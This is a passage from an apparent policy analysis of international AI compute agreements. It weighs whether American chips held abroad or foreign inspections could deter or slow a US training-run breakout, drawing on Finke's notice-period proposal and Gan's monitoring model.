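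Epoch AI's estimate for the first phase of Stargate UAE works out to about $30,000 per H100-equivalent. At that price, the collateral of nearly 5 million H100-equivalents abroad would cost about $150 billion to replace. American technology companies will spend more than four times that on compute in 2026 alone, and a government that thought superintelligence was within reach would probably accept the loss.

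The share of American compute held abroad is far too small to physically restrain a breakout. Finke recommends that countries give four months' notice before leaving a compute agreement, partly because the fastest frontier data center so far took about four months to build. But the United States already has the data centers. With 28 million H100-equivalents at home, it could finish the 10^28 run about ten days after the notice period ended, if it could use them all. For the run itself to last four months, the United States could have only 2.4 million usable H100-equivalents at home, so host countries would have to hold 93% of the American stock.

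A smaller share could still slightly reduce the monitoring an agreement needs. In Gan's model, an agreement holds when the monitoring needed to deter a secret advance costs no more than each country gains from cooperating. Doubling the time a rival has to respond halves the monitoring needed. Under Gan's square-root assumption, hosts that held 15% of American compute could lengthen an American research effort by about 8% and reduce the monitoring needed by a similar amount. They would have to hold three quarters to halve it. They could respond only after learning of the secret advance.

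Inspections abroad would help more as a trial, because inspectors could test their methods at a foreign site before asking to use them in Memphis or Abilene. They couldn't treat what they found as a fair sample, though, because companies may keep their largest training runs and newest models at home.

The United States could also reduce the collateral before leaving a treaty. If the world's stock kept doubling every nine months and American companies put every new chip at home, the share of that stock they hold abroad would fall from 15% to 7.5% in nine months, without moving any existing servers. A treaty that limited new chips would prevent this.

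Finke mentions a stronger arrangement, in which countries hold electronic keys to each other's AI infrastructure and any of them can stop development by withholding its key, but assumes for the rest of the analysis that no such system exists. If countries built one, it could cover chips in Texas as well as Lisbon, and the share of compute abroad would no longer affect who could stop a run.
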